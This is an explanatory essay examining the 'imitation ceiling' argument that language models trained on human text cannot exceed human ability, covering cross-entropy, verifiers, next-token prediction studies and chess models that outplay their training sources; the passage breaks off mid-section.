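# Whether training on human data keeps language models below superhuman ability

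## The argument that a model trained on human text stops at human level

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and they write by repeatedly picking a next piece and adding it to the text. The models acquire most of their knowledge by practising this prediction on a very large body of text, nearly all of it written by people. Critics have concluded that a system that learns by imitating people can become as able as people but no abler, a supposed limit called the imitation ceiling. Whether it exists depends partly on how the training works and partly on what "human level" means.

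### How a language model learns

A language model is built around a neural network, a long series of simple calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, starting with a stage called pretraining. The training software gives the network the beginning of a passage, and the network assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software compares these probabilities with the token the writer used, adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable, and moves on to the next case. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of general-purpose AI and its risks, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which does little more than continue text. Given a question, it may produce an answer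 or more questions, since web pages contain both.

Training a network to predict the next word leaves open how it arrives at its predictions. The Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this training to evolution, which favoured ancestors who reproduced, although a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, "it only predicts the next word" describes what the training rewards, and the calculations inside the network may be quite different.

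Developers then begin post-training. Part of this is further imitation, using example answers collected for the purpose. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts at a task, something scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. The scores can come from people who say which answers they prefer, or from a verifier, a procedure that determines without human judgement whether an answer is right. Training with a verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and developers use it mostly for mathematics and programming. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that over the preceding year the later training stages had started to match and overtake pretraining in the computing power they use.

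### Why checking can be easier than producing

A verifier is useful only if checking an answer is easier than finding it. Sudoku is the standard illustration. The solver must fill a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9. Solving a hard puzzle can mean trying many candidates and backing out of dead ends, but checking a completed grid only requires confirming that none of the 27 rows, columns and boxes has a repeated digit and that the starting digits are unchanged. A few lines of code can do this check, and so can a child who could not solve the puzzle.

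A model trained with a checker may not be limited to human level, because the checker can be much weaker than the solver. If a model learns from a sudoku checker, for example, the skill of human sudoku players doesn't obviously limit how good it can get.

Not every task is easier to check than to do. The AI researcher Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and that some ideas take far longer to check than to propose. Anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei also notes that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, a program can instantly mark answers to a competition mathematics problem, and with good test cases it can do the same for code. But an answer key is no help with a problem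 that nobody has solved, and a test suite catches only the faults that its writers thought to test for. The rules of sudoku don't have these limits, and neither does a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof.

### The objection as a chain of premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. The data come from people. Whatever the model learns in pretraining, it learns from things that people wrote. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without any human games, tests how much this matters, and so do language models that learn from text other models wrote.
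2. Training rewards matching the data. The closer the model's probabilities come to what people actually wrote, the better its score. DeepSeek-R1, a language model whose developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning, tests whether a different reward adds new ability. Literary writing tests the same premise where no program can check the answer.
3. A perfect match behaves like people. A model that reproduces human text exactly, errors included, will be right as often as the writers were and no more often. A chess model that learned from the games of weak players tests this, as does the difference between predicting a text and writing one.
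4. So ability stops at human level. Mathematical problems that had defeated mathematicians, and forecasting contests between people and machines, test this conclusion directly. Jobs that leave little written record test a neighbouring worry, that models may not even reach human level where the text is thin.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) state nearly this argument in *Transcendence* before looking for exceptions to it. People have goals when they write or play, such as answering a question or winning a game. The model is trained only to match the distribution of what those people produced, so "one might assume the model can, at best, match the performance of an expert". They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that plain imitation never beats the best of the people or programs whose behaviour the model copies.

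### What the training score rewards

The premise about matching has a precise basis. The usual pretraining score is the cross-entropy, which for a single question is

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

Here p(x) is the share of writers who give answer x, q(x) is the probability that the model assigns to x, and the sum runs over the possible answers. Lower values are better. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

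Suppose that a question about the capital of Australia turns up again and again in the training text, and that 70% of writers correctly put Canberra while 30% put Sydney. Suppose too that nothing in the surrounding text gives away which sort of writer is at work. A model that matches the writers assigns 0.7 and 0.3, and its cost is

−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.250 + 0.361 = 0.611 nats.

A better-informed model that assigns 0.9 to Canberra and 0.1 to Sydney pays

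−(0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.074 + 0.691 = 0.765 nats.

The second model's loss is slightly lower each time a writer says Canberra and much higher each time a writer says Sydney. A model that gives each city a probability of 50% has a lower average loss than the second model, at 0.693 nats. A model certain of the right answer would have infinite loss the first time a writer gave the wrong one. Average loss is lowest at exactly 70/30, so pretraining penalises a model for being right more often than its sources.

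Reinforcement learning with a verifier instead rewards correct answers. If Canberra earns one point and Sydney none, the 70/30 model earns 0.7 points on average and the 90/10 model earns 0.9. The best possible policy is to say Canberra every time, whatever share of writers said Sydney.

The example also leaves out how the software picks an answer from the model's probabilities. Cross-entropy in pretraining scores those probabilities, but a user sees only the answer. The temperature setting controls how strongly the software favours the likeliest output. With the temperature near zero, the 70/30 model would say Canberra nearly every time too. The formula alone therefore does not establish the objection's conclusion.

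The argument describes base models fairly well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that minimising cross-entropy pushes a model towards calibration. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Base models are often calibrated, but reinforcement learning may undo this, as it did for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The paper also shows that a calibrated model can do worse than its sources. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every date in the text is correct. This is because no pattern reveals a stranger's birthday, and the model produces a plausible date anyway. So if imitation does set a ceiling, a model may still fall short of it.

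The closest real counterpart of the Canberra example is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception or superstition. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 replied only that you smash a mirror, which is true but useless, and the largest replied that you get seven years of bad luck. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant, and within a family of models the larger ones were generally less truthful. This is what we would expect if the objection were right, since a larger model imitates human text better. The larger models did better on control questions that had the same form but involved no misconception, so the wording is a less likely explanation for their lower truthfulness.

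But the 58% came from a test that was harder for GPT-3 than an ordinary quiz, because Lin and colleagues had dropped many candidate questions that it reliably got right. The human score came from one person with internet access. Kalai and colleagues report that post-training has since reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in models' answers. This fits Lin and colleagues' recommendation to train models to do something other than imitate web text.

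### Superhuman compared with whom

The conclusion is ambiguous because people use "human level" to refer to at least four comparisons, and a system can pass one while failing another.

- A typical person. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a baseline of this kind: a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks under the same conditions as the machine.
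- The best expert. Morris and colleagues proposed a scale in 2024, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces. "Expert" on it means the 90th percentile of skilled adults, "virtuoso" the 99th, and "superhuman" means better than every human.
- Everyone in the training data, taken one at a time. This is the comparison in the proof by Zhang and colleagues. A chess program that learned from amateurs could beat every one of them and still lose to any grandmaster.
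- All experts together. Genewein and colleagues reserve "superintelligence" for a system that beats large groups of experts on virtually every task. As a rough picture they suggest tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

Even careful researchers label the same program differently. Genewein and colleagues call AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, superhuman in its domain. Morris and colleagues rate it one step lower on their scale, as a virtuoso, and give the top grade to later game programs.

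Even if a model can do no better in any subject than the people who wrote its training text, it can still surpass a typical person. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that a language model learns to mimic a group of people, and that no single member of the group can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well. A model that only matched the relevant specialist in each subject would have far broader abilities than any human being. The argument can still rule out a model that outdoes the best cryptographer at cryptography, or one that outdoes the whole profession working together.

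### Four different limits

"It only learned from human data" can also stand for several distinct complaints, and different changes would answer them.

One version of the argument is about the training objective. Cross-entropy loss rewards a model for matching the distribution of its training text. If 70% of writers answer a question correctly and 30% answer it incorrectly, the loss is lowest when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 70%, so training doesn't push the model to do better even if it could. Adding text from more writers with the same split would not change this, but a different reward might.

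Another argument is that human text contains mistakes, which a model learns if it imitates the text well. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) imagine an agent that learned to reason from human thought of 5,000 years ago and explained physical events by spirits. They argue that it would have to test its beliefs against the world to get past such errors. They say reinforcement learning has the same limit when the reward comes from human experts who judge an answer without seeing its consequences, because the agent cannot discover a strategy that the experts fail to appreciate.

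Even entirely accurate text can omit a skill or an idea. Genewein and colleagues discuss an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that systems trained mainly on human concepts cannot form new ones. They think it highly improbable that a modern model, trained on as much text as today's models get but all of it from before Newton, would arrive at general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. Nobody has enough pre-Newtonian text to run this thought experiment. Genewein and colleagues also allow that large groups of such models might get well past human level even if no single one could.

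The quantity of human text may also limit models, which have been growing faster than the supply of new text. Genewein and colleagues call the point at which the text runs out the "data wall". They consider it more likely to slow progress than to stop it, since models can generate their own data through search, simulation and practice. If a shortage of text did stop a model, it would do so at whatever level the model had reached, whether below a competent adult or well above any expert, so the shortage gives no particular reason to expect a stop at human level.

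Arguments for the ceiling often shift from one of these limits to another. Silver and Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, do this within a paragraph. They first claim that imitating humans "in isolation" probably cannot produce superhuman intelligence across many important tasks, which is about the objective. In support, they write that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the high-quality data that could still improve a strong system, which is about quantity. They then add that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie outside existing human data, which is about coverage. All three claims may be true, but they don't support one another much. An unlimited supply of human text would not change the objective, and a missing theorem is an obstacle only if a model cannot derive it from the mathematics in the text.

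Replies to the objection can make the same mistake, for instance by answering the worry about matching with machine-written data, which eases the shortage. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is more careful. It argues that learning to predict humans is enough, in principle, to surpass them, and treats it as a separate question whether present architectures, training methods and data are good enough to do so. One clear counterexample would refute the claim that imitation can never exceed its sources, but the claim that today's models do not exceed them has to be checked task by task, stating each time which humans the model is compared with.

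## Predicting text compared with writing it

One premise of the argument for a ceiling is that a model which matches human text perfectly will behave like the people who wrote it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, objects that models are pretrained to predict text, which can take far more ability than writing it. A person can write anything and the result is human text, but a model in pretraining has to give a high probability to the exact word the writer chose, in everything from casual chat to scientific papers.

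### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky's first example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. To write a line, someone can pick 89 and 97, multiply them on paper in about a minute, and write "8633, 89, 97". A model predicting the line from left to right gets 8633 first, so it has to factor 8633 to predict the next number. The schoolbook method is to try dividing by each prime in turn, which takes 24 divisions here because 89 is the 24th prime. If the primes came first in the line, the model would only have to multiply them.

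The training score rewards the extra ability. Suppose each number is one token, and a model has learned that a two-digit prime comes next but cannot factor. If it spreads its probability evenly over the 21 two-digit primes, its loss is ln 21 ≈ 3.04 nats. A model that can factor puts almost all its probability on 89, so its loss is close to zero. In the Canberra example, the better-informed model scored worse because the writers disagreed with one another. Here the writers all agree, provided that they put the smaller prime first. A model can therefore match them perfectly only by getting the answer right, which takes more skill than any of them used.

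Yudkowsky did not expect a GPT to do this with large primes, or to reverse a hash function, which scrambles a text into a short string and is quick to run but impractical to undo. A web page that lists each string before the text it came from is therefore easy to produce but nearly impossible to predict.

Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write, though to a lesser degree. Scientists write a results section after the experiment, but predicting its numbers requires knowing how the experiment will turn out. News reports record events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 post, gives the example of a doctor's note that a patient with a cough later developed a fever. The doctor only has to observe this, but a model needs something like a theory of the disease to predict such notes accurately. An author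 can also spend an hour editing a verse, while the model has a fixed number of calculation steps to predict each token.

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested the results-section example fairly directly in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They paired each of 200 recent abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a version that had different findings but still made sense. The 171 participating neuroscientists picked the real abstract 63.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Counting only answers from the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item raised this to 66.2%. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4%. The researchers counted the abstract to which a model assigned the higher probability as its choice, rather than asking it a question.

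The models did much worse when given only the sentences containing the results, so they were using the background and methods too. Luo and colleagues also found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. By the comparisons set out earlier, the models were better than individual experts at a narrow task, choosing between two finished answers. The result doesn't show how well a group of neuroscientists would have done with a week to work and access to a library.

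### People and models at the same guessing game

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) made a broader comparison in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, using two online games they built from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They paid the players, who were staff and advisers of their laboratory and members of a Facebook group.

In the first game, 60 people read random passages one token at a time, guessing each token once before seeing it. Their top-1 accuracy, the share of tokens they guessed correctly, averaged 29% over 18,530 guesses. GPT-3, a model from 2020, scored 56% on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many weights as GPT-3, beat every player. Seven people played for roughly five hours each and scored between 26% and 32%, so practice didn't seem to help much.

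The second game estimated perplexity, a measure closer to the pretraining score. Perplexity is e raised to the cross-entropy in nats, which equals the number of equally likely options that would leave a predictor just as uncertain. The model that split 70/30 between Canberra and Sydney has a perplexity of e^0.611 ≈ 1.84, slightly better than the 2 of a coin toss.

Nobody can state a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues had 54 people compare two at a time. Participants saw a passage with two possible next tokens, one from the real text and one from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million weights, and said how likely each was to be the real one. From 1,640 comparisons, the researchers estimated that people's perplexity over the whole vocabulary would be worse than GPT-2 small's.

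The accuracy result is more reliable than the perplexity estimate, which depends on people giving well-calibrated odds. Some players found the perplexity game's scoring hard to understand, and they could choose from only eleven probabilities between 1% and 99%. The accuracy game also put people at a disadvantage, because tokens are often fragments of words. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. They still thought it very unlikely that even the best players could beat models much larger than the smallest ones.

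The same people could write far more coherently than GPT-2. Writing coherently requires only one good continuation, while predicting text well requires assigning sensible probabilities to all the plausible ones. These systems were therefore better than typical people at predicting text but clearly worse at writing it.

Models may also have won largely because they know more facts, as Shlegeris and colleagues partly acknowledge. The best later evidence for this comes from studies of reading, in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025). People read predictable words faster. Until about 2022, the better a model predicted text, the more closely its probabilities tracked how long people spent on each word. With later models the relationship reversed, because they could predict words that readers could not.

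Oh and Linzen attribute the reversal to memory. Llama 3, a model from Meta, learned from as many as 15 trillion words, while an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million by the age of 12. A reader who doesn't know where Elvis Presley was born cannot predict "Tupelo". The mismatch with human readers was large for proper names, and it was worse for larger models. Models also recall the passage in front of them almost perfectly. When a passage appears a second time, they assign its words probabilities close to one, unlike people.

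Some of this evidence is correlational, and the comparison is with average readers, but it suggests that a good part of the models' lead comes from knowing and remembering more, rather than from working out answers that the writer didn't have to work out. This explains the neuroscience results less well because the findings were new, though having read an enormous amount of neuroscience must have helped the models. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) also cites several studies in which the probabilities models give to words differ from how often people supply those words to fill a gap in a sentence. Pretraining rewards predicting what a text contains, which is a separate task from predicting what people would guess.

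### Whether a hard task produces an able model

Yudkowsky's argument establishes that pretraining keeps rewarding improvement past human level, but not that any model will improve that far. A commenter under the post illustrated the gap with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but only in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption. A player who chooses at random still wins a third of the games, and you can't infer anything interesting about that player from how hard perfect play is.

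Much of the difficulty in internet text may come from cases too rare to affect the average loss much. Suppose one token in a billion is the first prime on a line of Yudkowsky's list. Learning to factor would then lower the average loss by about three billionths of a nat. A model with a limited number of weights would lower its loss more by learning another common idiom.

This point about limited resources is central to a long reply under the post. The commenter accepts that the task has no cap at human level, but disputes Yudkowsky's claim that it is "naked mathematical truth" that the GPTs' task is harder than being a human, and his conclusion that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do. The commenter points out that human brains also constantly predict what the senses will deliver, and that this task has no upper limit either. A physicist who helped to find the Higgs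 boson, for example, needed a predictive model of enormous numbers of particle collisions. Astral Codex Ten later drew the same parallel. If both tasks are unlimited, it makes little sense to compare perfect performance at one with ordinary human performance at the other.

The reply also questions the claim that predicting human error requires a mind more capable than the person who errs. The simplest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to work through the reasoning that leads to it, which is close to imitation. No realistic predictor could foresee random slips, however. On this view, whether a model comes to think like a person depends on the data it predicts, the design of its network and how much computation it has.

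Yudkowsky answered that he agreed the broader comparison was false and had not meant to make it. He was rebutting the claim that imitating humans gives a system no reason to acquire abilities that humans lack. Both sides agree that it does give a reason, and this defeats the version of the ceiling argument that rests on the training objective alone. They still disagree about whether models think like people, but the existence of a ceiling doesn't depend on the answer.

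### What a model can predict and what it will write

If a model predicted human text perfectly, and the software drew each token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, the output would contain mistakes as often as human text does, as the ceiling argument says. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who can play somebody's mistakes without being equally prone to them. The predictor may be less prone to mistakes than the people it imitates, but the user sees only its output. Given half of a struggling student's exam paper, it would finish the paper with the sort of mistakes that the student would make.

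The model's output therefore depends heavily on the prompt. The same model would write 89 after "8633," at the start of a line in the list of primes, because the human text there contains the right answer. It would answer an essay question with the sort of essay that people write. Always choosing the most likely output can remove some errors, as it does for a chess model in the next section, but the most likely essay is not necessarily better than the essays people write.

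The neuroscience test avoided this problem by using the models' probabilities directly. A base model asked to write a results section would have produced one plausible finding among many. Base models also scored two to four percentage points higher on the test than versions of the same models trained for conversation, so the training that makes a model easier to question may somewhat weaken its ability to predict.

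Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, show that base models can do more than ordinary sampling reveals. Their method favours answers that are probable as a whole. Suppose a model gives a 45% probability to a solution that begins with step A, and 27.5% to each of two solutions that begin with step B. Software that favours the most likely step at each point will lean towards B, which has a combined 55%, even though the most likely complete solution begins with A. Squaring the probabilities of the complete solutions and rescaling them to add up to 100% raises the probability of A from 45% to 57%.

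No program can list every possible solution to a real problem, so Karan and Du use an approximation. Their program picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and tends to keep the new version if the model assigns it a higher probability. With no further training and no verifier, this nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and beat it on some programming tasks. One of their three models had already had instruction training, so it wasn't a base model. The study also didn't compare the models with people, so the result is evidence of unused ability but doesn't show whether that ability is superhuman. The case of DeepSeek-R1 is relevant to whether reinforcement learning adds anything more.

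Another criticism of next-token prediction is that errors can build up in long answers. In pretraining, a model always continues text that somebody else wrote, but in use it continues its own. One commenter, defending an argument of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, wrote that each odd token takes the model further from anything it has learned to continue. The commenter had seen ChatGPT annotate a chess game, state wrongly that the queen had been captured, and then continue as if it had been. If every token had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being a fatal mistake, only 37% of thousand-token answers would avoid one.

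That calculation assumes that the model never corrects its mistakes. People also make mistakes while working something out, then go back and fix them. Human text contains some examples of this, but writers usually delete the mistake before anyone else reads the page. Developers can reward self-correction in post-training, so the criticism applies mainly to base models that work without self-correction.

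### Asking for an expert who does not exist

If the prompt decides what a model writes, perhaps the right prompt could bring out more than human ability. In 2023 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel put the ceiling argument to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. Sutskever replied that one could ask a sufficiently good model, "What would a person with great insight, wisdom, and capability do?", even if no such person existed. He said the insight would come from the data of regular people. Sutskever argued that to predict people well, a model has to work out the thoughts and ways of doing things behind their words, and that it could then guess how someone with a new combination of characteristics would act. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

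In the Canberra example, the text gave no clue about who was writing. If a page reads like the work of a geographer, a good model should give Canberra a probability much higher than 70%, because geographers in the training text rarely get it wrong. It is hard to dispute that a prompt describing an expert can likewise shift a model from the average writer towards the best writers in the data, but this method can't take it past them.

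A model should be able to surpass the people who wrote its training data where greater ability shows up in text as a pattern it can continue. For example, careful people make fewer arithmetic mistakes than careless ones, and a model could extend that pattern to a person who makes none, provided it can do the sums. Combining knowledge also looks promising. Nobody has read all of neuroscience, but the models in Luo and colleagues' test predicted the results of neuroscience studies better than people who had read parts of the field.

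Describing an expert author in the prompt should fail where the model lacks the ability to compute the answer. A model that can't factor 8633 gets no help from being told that a brilliant mathematician wrote the list of primes. The prompt can also make the wrong sort of text more likely. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, pages that announced a proof of it nearly always contained a mistake. An accurate predictor trained on the writing of that time would have continued such a page with another flawed proof, however good it was at mathematics. A request for superhuman wisdom has a similar problem, since most existing text presented as superhuman wisdom is fiction.

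### Models that have read only old books

Researchers can study extrapolation by training a model on text from before some date and testing it on what came afterwards. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a base model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

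*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar pattern for ten models and variants with cutoff dates from 1875 to 2023. Each one's cross-entropy, measured here in bits per byte, was between 19% and 42% higher on text from after its cutoff. A Llama model with a 2023 cutoff was among those at the top of that range, so the difficulty is not limited to models trained on Victorian text. Some of it is unavoidable, because no reader in 1930 could have worked out the names of future presidents.

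Programming is a fairer test because a capable reader could learn the rules from examples. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a set of Python exercises, with a few solved exercises as examples and 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved some of them. In one case, the examples included a function that moved each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model changed a plus sign to a minus to write the function that moved them back. Every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. Models of the same design trained on web data, including code, did far better, although the models trained on old text improved slowly with more training.

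The filtering was imperfect, and talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Other projects are harder to interpret here because they go beyond pretraining. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, for example, was built on a model of pre-1900 text, then trained further on physics texts and finally with reinforcement learning. The Python exercises do show that a model can learn from a prompt what it could not have learned from its training text, though only at a very elementary level. Talkie is also a weak model by modern standards. Levine and colleagues planned a successor at the level of GPT-3, and estimated that they could collect enough old text to reach the level of the original ChatGPT.

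## A chess model that beat the players it learned from

Chess allows a direct test of the imitation ceiling, because players have numerical ratings and a researcher can leave out games by anyone above a chosen strength. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on the games of weak players and measured how well the models played. Two of the three played much better than the strongest players in their training data, without any reward for winning.

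A rating summarises a player's past results, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A player rated 200 points higher should score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win, and a player rated 500 points higher should score about 95%.

### Three models and three rating limits

The games came from Lichess, a free chess website, whose full collection held about a billion games from January to October 2023. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. Each model had 50 million weights and learned to predict the next character of a game record such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models received no board positions, rules or player ratings.

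Each model then played 100 games against Stockfish at each of three levels. Stockfish is one of the strongest chess programs, but it is designed to play some worse moves at its lower levels. The researchers had estimated these three levels at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 on the Lichess scale. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, where the software almost always picks the most likely output, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, where the software draws each output in proportion to its probability, neither model passed its limit. The 1500 model did not pass its limit even at the low temperature.

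The models never played against the people whose games they were trained on, so the comparison depends on ratings. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), who reused these models in *Mixture of Masters*, found that no two of the chess papers they surveyed estimated ratings in the same way. They also point out that a weakened Stockfish, unlike a weak human player, can look far ahead and then pick a bad move. These problems are unlikely to explain a 500-point lead over the best players in the training data, but the 1300 model's 200-point lead is less certain.

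Earlier chess models had shown the same effect. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe nine models of human play, one for each rating level from 1100 to 1900. Each model plays above the level of its training games. The researchers compare playing the weakest model to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

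### Why an exact copy cannot beat the best player

Zhang and colleagues call it "transcendence" when a model outperforms every one of its sources. To define this, let f₁ to f_k be the k players, where f_i(y|x) is the probability that player i makes move y in position x. If every player contributes equally to the data for every position, the model with the lowest possible cross-entropy is their average:

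f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x)

Let R(f) be the average reward that f earns over the test positions, for instance one point for each best move. A model f̂ transcends its sources when

R(f̂) > max R(f_i)

where the right-hand side is the score of the best single player.

An exact copy of the average can't do this. The expected reward in a position is the reward for each move multiplied by the probability of playing it, so mixing the players' probabilities mixes their rewards in the same proportions:

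R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(f_i) ≤ max R(f_i)

If three players find the best move 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, a model that samples from their average finds it 40% of the time, less often than the best player. A bigger network or more games would not change this, since the proof already assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit any pattern.

The proof depends on the model copying its sources' probabilities. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) emphasises that a learner can match a demonstrator's reward without copying its probabilities. For example, if two moves both win, the learner can choose either, even if the player it learned from always prefers one of them.

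### How a low temperature acts as a vote

The software normally applies a temperature τ by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescaling the results so that they add up to 100%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, which makes likely moves even more likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely move approaches 100%.

Suppose a position has five legal moves, and every player finds the best one 40% of the time and plays each of the others 15% of the time. Every player is wrong more often than right, but the mistakes are spread evenly, so at a low temperature the model plays the best move every time.

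Now suppose the players share a mistake. They choose one tempting wrong move 45% of the time, the best move 40% of the time, and each of the other three 5% of the time. The players find the best move as often as before, but at a low temperature the model never plays it.

| Temperature | Scattered mistakes: best move | Shared mistake: best move | Shared mistake: tempting wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|
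| 1 | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 43% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 38% | 62% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 24% | 76% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

In the shared-mistake case, lowering the temperature slightly helps a little, because it removes the three rare bad moves. Lowering it further makes the model worse than the players.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, a model can beat the best player at some sufficiently low temperature if and only if it would beat that player by always choosing the most probable move. The outcome therefore depends on which move is most probable in each position, and the best move can be the most probable without having more than half the probability.

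At a low temperature, the model can play the best move even if no individual player favours it. Suppose one player chooses the best move 45% of the time and otherwise grabs a pawn, while another chooses it 45% of the time and otherwise gives a pointless check. Their average gives 45% to the best move and 27.5% to each mistake, so the model plays the best move. A low temperature can also improve on a single player who plays perfectly except for occasional random moves, because it removes those moves.

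To see where the improvement came from, the researchers used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move in 100 games by the 1000 model. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average estimate from 37.8% to just under 40%, with gains of more than five percentage points in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time instead of 22.6%. This fits how weak players tend to lose. They play reasonably for most of the game and then make a serious blunder, so removing a few blunders can change the result without changing most of the moves.

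The vote is partly a metaphor, since most positions after about move 15 have never occurred before and nobody has voted on them. The model has to judge them by their similarity to others, which it can do for some new positions but not all. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested this in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, although their model learned from Stockfish's moves, not people's. They removed from its training data every position that can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, such as one with three white queens. The model solved 54.7% of puzzles with such positions, compared with 58.8% of ordinary ones. On artificial boards with as many as 15 knights, it still made a legal move 90% of the time but matched Stockfish's choice only 2% of the time.

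### Why the 1500 model did not pass its limit

Zhang and colleagues think the games of stronger players weren't varied enough for a vote to work. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes additional random errors, but that the difference between 1500- and 2000-rated players isn't just random error. A 1500-rated player's remaining mistakes come from things that players at that level generally don't understand, so averaging doesn't remove them.

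To check this, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. Moves varied most with the limit at 1000 and least with the limit at 1500. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly observes that simulated agents have many ways to be mediocre at a task but usually few ways to be excellent.

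This is reasonable but thin evidence. It compares only three sets of games, and positions that recur so often are mostly openings and endgames. The 1000 and 1300 models also reached about the same rating, as one would expect if the models' design, not their training data, limited them to about 1500. Frisoni and colleagues provide some evidence against that explanation. They trained several models of the same size further on grandmasters' games. The best one had first learned from Lichess players of every strength, and it did much better than the three models with rating limits. Network size therefore doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, but the training runs may have differed in other ways.

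### Three ways to outdo the sources

Abreu and colleagues looked more generally at what the training data must contain. They created a fictional world with about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts. They invented the names so that a pretrained model could not already know the answers. Simulated experts, each with a different set of beliefs, wrote paragraphs about this world. The researchers trained language models on these paragraphs, then asked the models to complete statements of fact.

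A model can outdo the experts it learned from by cancelling their errors, as the chess models did. In this experiment, each expert knew a random share of the facts and believed random falsehoods about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, a GPT-2 model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. On average, 20 of the 100 experts give the right answer to a question. The other 80 give many different wrong answers, so the number who agree on any one of them is rarely close to 20.

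A model can also learn which expert to follow on each topic. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 30% of questions about cryptography, while a cryptographer does the reverse. Each would score 60% on a test with equal numbers of both. If they write equally often about both subjects, a model that samples from the mixture also scores 60%. But if the specialist writes 80% of the text on each subject, the model scores

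0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%.

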